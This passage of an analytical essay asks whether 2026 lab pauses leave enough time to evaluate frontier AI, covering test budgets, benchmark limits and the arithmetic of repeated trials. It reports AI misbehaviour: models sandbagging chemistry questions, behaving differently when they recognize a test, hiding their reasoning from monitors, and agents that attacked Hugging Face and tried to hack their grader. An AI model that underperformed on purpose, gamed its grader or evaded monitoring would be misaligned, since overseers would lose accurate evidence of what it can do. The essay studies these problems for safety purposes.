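A third method is to let the model work for longer. Testers usually limit the number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, partly to save money. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised these limits far above the usual level. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Raising the limit from one million tokens to ten million added about 12 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard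 mathematics problems, though this is a rough figure based on only twelve of the problems. On a well-known coding test, nearly doubling an already generous limit added 0.3 points.

The cybersecurity results matter most for decisions about pausing. The institute gave ten models 71 hacking exercises, with up to 50 million tokens for each attempt. All ten were still improving at the limit, so even this test didn't measure the most they could do. Newer models also made better use of large limits than older ones, so a lab that keeps the same limit will underestimate each new generation by more.

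Other evidence suggests that more time can make little difference. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reported that a much larger token budget barely helped one unnamed model on Cybench, another set of hacking exercises. The testers worked this out by checking which finished runs would still have succeeded under a lower limit. The runs had limits of 2.5 and 5 million tokens, so they couldn't show what would have happened at 50 million. Weaker models may also get stuck. In the British tests, the oldest of five models in a long simulated network attack stopped improving early, apparently because the remaining steps were too hard for it. More time helps when a model is making progress, but testers may have to run the longer test to find out whether it is.

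Testers can also let a model try again after a wrong answer. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions on each attempt, which raised scores by 6 to 17 points depending on the test. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the gain was about 9 points when the model was told only that its answer had been saved, and 25 when it was told whether the answer was right. A hacker usually gets this feedback automatically, since an attack either works or fails. Tests that allow only one submission are therefore a poor guide to what a hacker could do with a model.

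The last method, fine-tuning, means training the model a little further on examples of the task. It is slower than the others because someone has to collect the examples, run the training and repeat the tests. But in the cases that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, it typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The effects can be large and uneven. When OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to follow instructions, the model improved at following instructions as much as it would have with at least 3,900 times the training compute, but it did not improve on many standard language tests.

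Fine-tuning may give a model new abilities as well as reveal ones it already had, and testers often can't tell which. The difference hardly matters for safety, because someone who stole the model could do the same training. GPT-4's outside testers couldn't fine-tune it, but the lab always can if it has the time and staff.

### How many attempts are enough?

Even with the right prompt and tools, a model may succeed only occasionally. Suppose it completes a dangerous task once in every 1,000 attempts. The chance of seeing at least one success in *k* independent attempts is then 1 − 0.999^*k*. McFadyen and colleagues made five attempts at each task under each set of conditions, which would give about a 0.5% chance of seeing a success. Testers would almost certainly conclude that the model couldn't do the task.

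To have a 95% chance of seeing a success, testers need 0.999^*k* to be no more than 0.05, which takes 2,995 attempts. If each attempt lasts eight hours and the lab can run 100 at a time, the 30 batches take ten days. The table gives the same calculation for other success rates.

| How often the model succeeds | Attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it | Time at eight hours each, 100 at a time |
|---|---|---|
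| 1 in 10 | 29 | 8 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100 days |

Even a success rate of one in 1,000 is worrying, because criminals, or agents that have escaped their sandbox, will succeed about a thousand times if they make a million attempts.

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is short but of some use for testing. Ten days of testing would fit inside it if the testers had everything ready on the first day and only one task to test. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate for slowing the approach to self-improving AI. He compares the wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour while driving near a canyon in thick fog.

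Labs can save time by using more computers. Running 1,000 attempts at a time cuts the ten days to one. A lab that has paused a large training run should have computers to spare, so its pause may help with testing in a way that a simple delay in release doesn't. But more computers don't shorten the eight hours that a single attempt takes, and the attempts can be very expensive. Anthropic put the cost of one of its cryptographic discoveries at about $100,000. At that price, 2,995 attempts would cost about $300 million.

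The calculation also assumes that the attempts fail by chance. If they fail because the prompt is discouraging or the model lacks a tool, 3,000 identical attempts will reveal no more than five attempts did. Testers do better to divide their time between repeating a good approach and trying different ones, since they rarely know in advance which will help more. They also need a quick way to recognize success. A program can check whether an attempt at a hacking exercise succeeded, but after the model spent about a week finding the AES attack, two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

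### Abilities that turned up late

Mythos Preview came out in April 2026. By June, Anthropic had used it to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. (Browsers use digital signatures to check that a website is genuine.) HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. The work took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 of computing. The researcher who supervised it knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

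The discovery nearly didn't happen. The model worked as a team of agents, and two of them looked into the decisive idea. The first rejected it as unworkable, but the second kept going and found a way to use it. Breaking the smallest version of HAWK then took about 2^38 steps, roughly 67 million times fewer than the 2^64 or so that experts had expected. No one had put HAWK into use, so no data was at risk.

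*some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that the attack extended well-known tools that were "lying around" and didn't need fundamentally new mathematics. The post calls this particularly concerning because AI is well suited to such work. If so, the same model can probably make other discoveries of this kind, and nobody will know of them until someone pays for the search. A hundred searches like the one on HAWK would cost about $10 million and could all run in the same 60 hours, though checking the results might take much longer.

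The other late discoveries came from the public. Two weeks after OpenAI publicly released Astra as GPT-6 Astra, *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher*, by the blogger prinz (2026), reported that the model had solved coded German radio messages from the First World War, which were on a well-known list of 50 unsolved ciphers. Carter Church, an AI engineer, then used the model to decode a letter to one of Napoleon's generals that had sat unread in an online archive. It took six hours, with one prompt and one image of the letter, according to *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 217-year-old Napoleonic code in just six hours* (Tyson, 2026).

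Dozens of other solutions followed, some by people using Anthropic's models. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer, keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers. He said in October that AI had cracked most of them since mid-September, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). He expects a few to remain unsolved for years because models have too little related material to work with.

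OpenAI had no particular reason to test its model on old letters. The ciphers are harmless, but they show why some abilities are discovered late. Six hours is far less than the roughly four weeks for which OpenAI delayed Astra, so a longer delay would not have revealed this one unless somebody had thought to test for it. Church told reporters that he needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking. He and the others contributed an interest in a problem that OpenAI's staff had probably never considered.

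Holding back a model's release also keeps away the thousands of curious people who would discover what it can do. A lab can partly make up for this by giving early access to specialists in many fields, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. If a model has a skill as dangerous as breaking a cipher that people still use, a lab would much rather have these specialists discover it than the public.

### Doing something once and doing it every time

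A dangerous ability often has to work only once to do harm. An attacker who breaks into a hospital's network on the fortieth attempt has still broken in. Safeguards have to work every time, so a model that refuses to help with an attack 39 times and helps on the fortieth has failed. Testers therefore need to know both the best a model can do and how often its safeguards fail, and a single average score doesn't measure either.

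Researchers at Google measured the second of these in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026). They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, with small changes of wording or picture within each family. The researchers asked 18 models every question six times.

The strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly, four times each, or 16 right answers in a row. For each question, the researchers take the model's six answers and calculate the share of possible groups of four that contain no mistakes. If five of the six answers are right, the ordinary score is 83%, but only five of the 15 possible groups exclude the wrong answer, so the strict score is 33%. The researchers then multiply the strict scores of the four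 questions to get the family's score.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% on the strict measure, which required them to be right every time. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the strict measure.

If mistakes were spread randomly and evenly, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The best models did far better than that because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions it got right on some tries and wrong on others. Repeating a question reveals the inconsistent failures. To find the consistent ones,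 testers have to write new variants, and the variant that a model fails may look no harder than the rest. In one family of questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few problems.

Letting a model think longer helped with some of these mistakes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon improved from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions when it could reason at length, but only from 67% to 70% on questions about what was in a picture. Nearly three-quarters of all wrong answers came from misreading an image.

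The exam makes models look less reliable than they are on everyday questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of their trial models had got wrong. People individually answered about 91% of the original questions correctly. None of the questions concern safety, but the same arithmetic applies to testing a safeguard. If a model behaves well in all 100 test runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, testers need the same 2,995 runs as before, this time with no failures.

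A single run can mislead in ordinary tests too. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) repeated its tests three times and found that only 79% gave the same verdict each time. The models' overall scores hardly changed, because the differences averaged out over many tasks. A few runs are therefore enough for a lab to rank its models, but it needs many more to learn whether a model can carry out a particular attack, because it can't rely on an average across tasks.

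### How long testers get

Little public data shows how many days evaluators have before a model's release, and the best-known figures describe their effort instead. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its main study of the length of tasks AI can complete, according to Starace. It spent less on the others and treats all of its results as lower bounds on what the models can do. This work was for a research paper, and testers working toward a launch date may well have less time.

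Testers may also be working on the wrong version of a model. Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute two successive versions of Mythos Preview, and the institute's first evaluation covered the earlier one. McFadyen and colleagues report that the later version became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. Anyone who relied on the first evaluation would have underestimated the model, and giving the institute more time with the old version wouldn't have solved this. Testers need the lab to stop changing the model while they work, which is one of the more useful things a pause can provide.

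Good tests also take a long time to write, and models change in the meantime. Kelly and colleagues wrote their first questions in May and June 2026 and finished the variants in late July. Four people then had to answer each original question without help. Of the 251 question families that passed this check, the researchers threw out 115 because of ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers or similar faults. By the time they ran the exam, Google had retired one of the models they had used to develop it. Sixteen of the 18 models they tested came out after they had finished collecting questions.

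These were short questions that most people can answer in a minute or two. Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon, or quietly sabotage research, requires rarer experts and more careful checking. A lab that writes such tests in a hurry before a launch probably won't have time to find out if nearly half of them are faulty. A pause of a few weeks is long enough to run existing tests thoroughly. Writing and checking good new ones may take several months. That is longer than any training pause of 2026 so far, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's early release holds were long enough.

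### Studying how a model behaves and why

Beyond whether a model succeeds, alignment researchers want to know what it is trying to do and whether it would act the same way elsewhere, since some models behave differently when they detect signs of a test. The simplest method is to read what models write and look for patterns. This used to be slow, but other models can now do much of the reading. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Fable 5.2 examined failures that accounted for more than 5,500 wrong answers and labeled their causes. It found that in 8% of the wrong answers, a model had answered a familiar version of the question and missed the detail that made it different. A second model agreed about the cause in 84% of cases, but people only spot-checked the labels.

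That habit seems harmless in a riddle, but it would be more serious in an agent that has learned how a kind of task usually goes and doesn't notice that this time it has reached a real company's computers. Anthropic's Mythos 5 made a similar mistake in the summer, when it took the real internet for a simulation. With more time, researchers could set up many such situations and change one detail at a time to see which details the model ignores.

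Researchers can also study a model's internal calculations to explain why it behaves as it does, a field called interpretability. Amodei has compared the goal to an extremely accurate MRI scan and thinks researchers have a real chance of reaching it, but he warned that AI as a whole is further ahead than interpretability and advancing very quickly. Interpretability may be the strongest reason for extra time, because working out what a model's calculations mean requires ideas that nobody has had yet, whereas running an evaluation 3,000 times mostly takes money. A six-week pause is unlikely to produce many of those ideas, but a year or two might.

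Labs hope AI will shorten this work by doing much of the safety research, but Lifland calls their plans for this "nebulous". Checking the AI's research could still take people a long time. After the AES discovery, Anthropic's researchers spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to check the model's result and writing it up. Anthropic expects checking to become the bottleneck in cryptography, as it already has with ordinary software flaws. Safety research may well have the same problem, and the people checking it would also have to consider whether the model was trying to mislead them.

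## What would more time leave unknown?

With longer runs, better questions and more attempts, a lab will learn some of what it would otherwise have missed about a model. Other things will stay unknown because nobody yet has a reliable way to find them out. A pause helps with these only if somebody invents a method before it ends.

### Tests that have become too easy

A test can tell two models apart only while their scores are in the middle. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* points out that a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%, and a good model and an extremely good one both score 100%. Models improve so fast that they don't spend long in that middle range.

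METR measures difficulty in human time instead, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff pay skilled professionals to do each task and average the times of those who succeed. They then run a model on every task six times and fit a curve for the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

The values of *a* and *b* come from the model's results. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve equals one half, where log *t* = *a*/*b*. A model with a two-hour horizon should therefore succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. Most of the tasks involve programming, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can grade them.

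By early 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks. It estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) attributed the wide interval to the small number of very long tasks and the fact that METR had often guessed how long they would take a person. Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) found that fixing one statistical mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. By May METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

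In November, METR published a new version with much longer tasks and open-ended ones that call for judgment (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. But most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

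At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). By late 2027, METR would need tasks of about ten working weeks to challenge models as much as week-long tasks do now. Suppose it wanted 50 such tasks and had two people try each one. With week-long tasks this takes about 4,000 hours, or two years of one person's work. With ten-week tasks it takes 20 years of work, and even if everybody started on the same day, they would need longer than the six weeks by which Anthropic has delayed its next pretraining run. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* makes a similar complaint about cost, and describes how Anthropic ended up asking its own researchers whether Claude could replace an entry-level colleague. (They said no.)

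More time can fix this only if models stop improving while people write the tasks. A release hold doesn't stop them from improving, because training continues during the hold.

The judgment tasks are a harder problem. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's employees found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 show signs of progress at designing evaluations, reaching "borderline above the bar" where models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But METR has only a few tasks like these, so it's hard to say how quickly models are improving at them. Another six weeks also wouldn't remove the need for an expert to grade each answer, or the risk that experts may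 fail to recognize a research idea better than their own.

These abilities matter most for recursive self-improvement, because a model that can choose good research directions needs people much less than one that only writes code. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks its employees actually assign them than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from OpenAI and Google and found that, at an 80% success rate, models could handle real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. But METR's tasks come with clear instructions and need no background, while an employee's request may depend on months of earlier conversations. Some of the gap probably reflects missing context, which a company could supply, so the figures don't show that the models lack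 the underlying skill.

Even evaluators with unusual access have had to rely on thin evidence. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on one task about training a small language model quickly, plus a questionnaire and an interview with Anthropic. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research but wasn't certain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more internal information, but much of it had several plausible interpretations. Its central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Across that range, progress that used to take a year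 would take between four and about nine months.

METR's defenders can reply that the trend is more reliable than any single measurement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Changing the tasks affects the trend more. When METR expanded its task set in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found that going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

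METR's chart is better at showing how fast models are improving than how capable a particular model is, which is what a lab needs to know if it has promised to stop at a certain level of ability. Labs have sometimes dealt with this uncertainty by assuming the worst. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra protections because they couldn't rule out that the models would help someone build a biological or similar weapon, as Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes.

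### Models that recognize a test

Repeating a test reduces the error that comes from chance, but not the error that comes from a model noticing the test and behaving differently. Suppose a model recognizes 95% of a lab's tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves 2% of the time when it thinks the situation is real. The lab will measure a failure rate of 0.1%, though the rate in real use could be 20 times higher. Running 100,000 more such tests would make the lab's estimate more precise but no closer to the rate in real use.

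Models have been able to tell tests from real use for some time. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones and asked which were which. The score is the chance of rating a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

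Recognizing a test affects how models behave. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as hiding information from its users, and the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But models took fewer covert actions when they thought about being in a test than when they didn't, so some of the improvement may have come from better recognition of tests.

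Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake in the summer when it took the real internet for a simulation. A lab therefore can't assume that a model will act carefully when it suspects it is in a simulation. Amodei notes that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also tried to hack the program that was grading them. If such an attempt succeeds, the score is meaningless. METR has people check suspicious runs for cheating, which is one reason its evaluations take at least one to two weeks.

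A model may also fail on purpose. In one of Schoen and colleagues' scenarios, o3 read in a document that the developers wouldn't deploy a model that did too well at chemistry. It then deliberately got some chemistry questions wrong. The researchers could tell because the model had written down its plan.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors could detect models that hide their abilities. One team trained several models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. The auditors had more success recovering the hidden abilities with a little further training on a correct demonstration. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. This is fairly good news for a lab that only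 wants to know what its model can do, since the training takes little time. But people had trained the models in the experiment to hide abilities under a simple condition, and further training may work less well on a future model that underperforms without having been trained to.

Researchers can also interfere with the model's sense that it is in a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports that when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that awareness, the model misbehaved more in some of the tests. This gives a lab a better estimate than the ordinary test does, but it depends on finding the right internal activity, and researchers can't easily tell how much they have missed. Interpretability research may eventually solve this.

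### Reasoning that reveals less

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is often the simplest way to find out why a model did something. It's how Schoen and colleagues knew that o3's wrong answers were deliberate. But the written reasoning is not a complete record. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answer into questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

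The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. The institute thinks other methods can't yet fully replace written reasoning as evidence. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that a model's ability to reason without writing closely follows improvements in pretraining.

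If that relationship continues, the problem will grow with each stronger pretrained model, even if no one intends it. The kind of pause therefore matters too. Postponing a pretraining run gives the lab more time with models whose reasoning people can still partly read, whereas a release hold leaves it free to pretrain a successor that may be harder to study. Anthropic's present delay is of the first, more useful kind, but six weeks is a short time to find a replacement for the best evidence researchers have.

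A model that can solve a problem silently may still write down its reasoning most of the time, particularly on long tasks with many steps. Labs can therefore keep catching some bad behavior for years by reading that reasoning, but they can no longer treat a clean record as proof that nothing was wrong.

### Findings that may not carry over

Even a complete understanding of today's models might not apply to tomorrow's. Pretraining loss does fall very regularly as compute increases. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) describes this as a power law, L ≈ A·C^−α, where L is the loss, C is the compute, A is a constant and α is about 0.05. Ten times as much compute therefore reduces the loss by about 11%. Labs can use this to predict the average quality of a model's predictions before training it, but not the model's skills.

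Trends in broad skills such as programming are less exact but still useful. In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year and gave a one-in-five chance that it would pass 40. By March that looked too cautious. The November figure of about a work week is close to 40 hours, though METR measured it on different tasks. At the current rate of doubling, the difference between 24 and 40 hours is less than three months of progress. A lab could plan around an error of that size if the rate stayed steady. But Amodei believes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because AI is helping to build AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and warned that other abilities may not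 have sped up in the same way.

Behavior is harder to extrapolate from one model to the next than skill is. Someone who had spent six months studying only GPT-5.6 Sol would have had little reason to predict that Astra would never go after the decoys in OpenAI's test, because Sol often did. OpenAI's training caused that improvement, but a different change in training could just as easily introduce a fault the older model lacked.

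Some knowledge carries over from one model to the next. A sandbox that contains one model is a reasonable place to start testing the next, and a well-designed test stays useful until it becomes too easy for models. Research into how training produces a behavior should also stay useful longer than a description of how one model behaves. This is partly why Amodei wants embedded evaluators to examine a lab's training processes as well as its finished models. A lab could test an explanation of how training produces a behavior by training several small models in different ways and checking whether the behavior appears as predicted. Knowledge is least certain to carry over from models that people can still check to models that outperform every human checker, because no experiment on the weaker models fully reproduces that situation.

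### What a release hold gives up

Wide use reveals behavior that no testing team would find in a reasonable time. If a model does something alarming in one conversation out of a million, 10,000 test conversations have about a 1% chance of including it. A hundred million real conversations would include about 100 cases. Users are also more varied than testers. For example, some set Astra to work on old ciphers.

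Another month of the same tests would probably not have stopped OpenAI from releasing a bad update to ChatGPT in April 2025. The new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that its usual tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. Users noticed the problem almost immediately, and the company began withdrawing the update three days after launch.

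Supporters of gradual release also worry about large jumps in capability. If a lab holds back its models for a year while its research continues, then at the current pace the next public model may be able to do tasks ten times as long as the last one could. Schools, employers and network defenders would have to adapt to the whole change at once. Several smaller releases would let them adjust gradually and report problems to the lab.

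Some of the evidence consists of real harm. Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic learned a great deal about how attackers use its model, but the victims were harmed in the process. A company can withdraw a flattering chatbot within days, but it can't recover stolen files. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, even one case would do too much harm to be an acceptable way of finding out.

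Gradual release is therefore a good way to learn about common, easily noticed faults whose effects a lab can undo, but not about rare catastrophes. It may also miss the problem that led to most of the pauses of 2026, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test that involved no customers. A lab can get some of the benefit at lower risk by starting with a small group of users, as OpenAI did with Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions. But a group small enough to supervise closely is less likely to do something nobody expected.

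### How much time would be enough?

Amodei argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He expects labs to gain that time by slowing down together, and he assumes they would use it for alignment. He worries that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as the ones in July, but more capable, could take over the whole internet. If he is right, even one extra year would at least double the time left to prepare.

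The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland belongs to, sets a higher standard. It wants to prevent the development of AI that could threaten humanity's existence until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely. Lifland expects this to take many years, even with AI's help, and assumes that the United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so a long enough slowdown would probably need an international agreement. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would have American labs resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

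Part of this disagreement is about the goal. Suppose two years of work reduce the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 4%. That would be a great reduction, as Amodei promised in September, but hardly anyone would call a 4% chance of catastrophe very small. Both sides could be right up to this point. In November, Amodei went further and wrote that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, but he didn't say how many years this would take. Lifland thinks Amodei believes a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough, though Lifland acknowledges that Amodei never says so explicitly.

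They also seem to disagree about what kind of problem alignment is. Amodei thinks the risk depends heavily on how carefully companies train their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. If the theory is right, a year or two of careful work could achieve a lot, since labs already know how to build stronger sandboxes and write better tests. If researchers still lack some of the basic ideas, nobody can say how long it will take to find them, so "many years" is also a guess.

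The evidence from 2025 and 2026 partly supports each side. With a year or two, labs could probably learn much more about models like today's, including many of those models' hidden abilities. That would make the next generation safer if it resembles this one. It's much harder to see how the same work would give anyone high confidence about a superintelligent model, because researchers are still looking for a replacement for written reasoning and can't yet be sure that a model that behaves well in a test will behave well outside it.

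## How far does a pause at one lab delay more capable AI?

Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability. Anthropic has so far postponed one training run by six weeks. About nine delays of that length would add up to a year, but a lab that starts a run six weeks late usually ends up much less than six weeks behind. If its rivals carry on, the field as a whole may be delayed even less.

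### Days on the calendar and days of progress

A calendar delay is how late a lab starts or finishes something. A capability delay is how late AI reaches a given level of ability. Suppose a lab planned to finish a model on March 1 but finishes it on April 12. Its researchers spent the extra weeks improving the training data, so the model is as good as one the lab would have had on April 7 without the delay. The calendar delay is 42 days, but the capability delay is five days.

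How far a pause delays more capable AI depends on where gains in capability come from. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that recent gains have come mostly from algorithmic progress, which means finding methods and data that get more ability out of the same compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates of training compute have typically been too high. Researchers can keep looking for algorithmic improvements while a pretraining run is on hold, whereas postponing a run would hold up nearly all progress if gains came mainly from ever larger runs.

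They may even have more computers to do it with. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose the chips freed by a postponed run increase the compute for experiments by a quarter. Since 1.25^0.45 is about 1.11, research would go about 11% faster during the delay, and the lab would recover four to five days of a 42-day delay. The exponents are rough, and Anthropic hasn't said how it is using the chips.

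A lab can also keep improving models it has already pretrained. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Anthropic worries that a limit on pretraining would push labs to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. A long pretraining delay could have the same effect.

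A toy formula puts these pieces together. It is only an aid to thinking, and nobody has fitted it to data. Let *s* be the share of a lab's progress that stops during a pause, *D* the length of the pause in days, and *L* the lab's lead over the next lab, also in days. Then:

delay at the lab = *s* × *D*

delay at the frontier ≤ the smaller of *s* × *D* and *L*

The value of *s* is 1 if a lab stops everything and close to 0 if it only holds a release. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's forecasting model gives a delay of only two to three days for Anthropic's 42-day postponement. This implies that *s* is about 5% to 7%, so Anthropic would keep well over nine-tenths of its usual progress.

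The second line of the formula matters more for long pauses. If a lab that is three months ahead stops completely for a year, its nearest rival reaches the same level after three months and keeps going, so more capable AI arrives only three months late. Amodei says American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. On that basis, no lab could gain the year or two he wants by pausing on its own, even if it stopped completely. A lab that isn't in the lead can't delay the frontier at all.

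The formula wrongly treats rivals as independent. Lifland and colleagues point out that if American labs slow down, Chinese companies have less capable models to distill from (train their own models on) and worse algorithms to steal. To that extent, a pause by the leading lab also slows the labs behind it, and may delay the frontier by more than *L*. Pauses can also coincide. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that safety problems had slowed OpenAI this autumn by about as much as Anthropic's delay. When the two leading labs lose the same number of days, the limit on the delay becomes their lead over the third lab.

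Each day of delay also holds back more capability than it used to. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The logarithm of perplexity, which drops as a model gets better at predicting text, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. The faster trend covers less than a year, and OpenAI measured it on text from its own codebase, so the trend may overstate progress elsewhere. If it holds, the two or three days that Lifland expects from Anthropic's delay would equal two or three weeks of progress at the old pace.

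### What the AI Futures Project's model predicts

Most published estimates of how much delay a measure would cause come from one model, which the AI Futures Project built to forecast how AI speeds up AI research. The model's milestones include a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which is as good at AI research as the best humans and fully automates it, and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which can automate nearly all white-collar work. People in the field use "takeoff" or "intelligence explosion" to mean the period of accelerating progress that leads to such systems and continues past them.

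Lifland's median estimate is that the pretraining delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two to three days. The estimate assumes that other research continues, and the group thinks it is slightly too low. It also leaves out the transfer of staff to safety work that Rojas reported. Under Tadepalli's formula, a transfer that removed 5% of the labor in capabilities research would slow progress by nearly 3%, or about ten days over a year. Outsiders don't know the true percentage, but a transfer that lasted a year could easily matter more than the postponed run.

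Lifland expects a longer delay from Anthropic's 14-day waiting period if the company keeps to it throughout takeoff, with a median of about two weeks for SAR and four weeks for TED-AI. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants lawmakers to require would delay SAR by about two months and TED-AI by about 3.5 to 5 months. For the longer wait, the group generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement to a model. A rule that covered only major new models would let labs use smaller improvements immediately.

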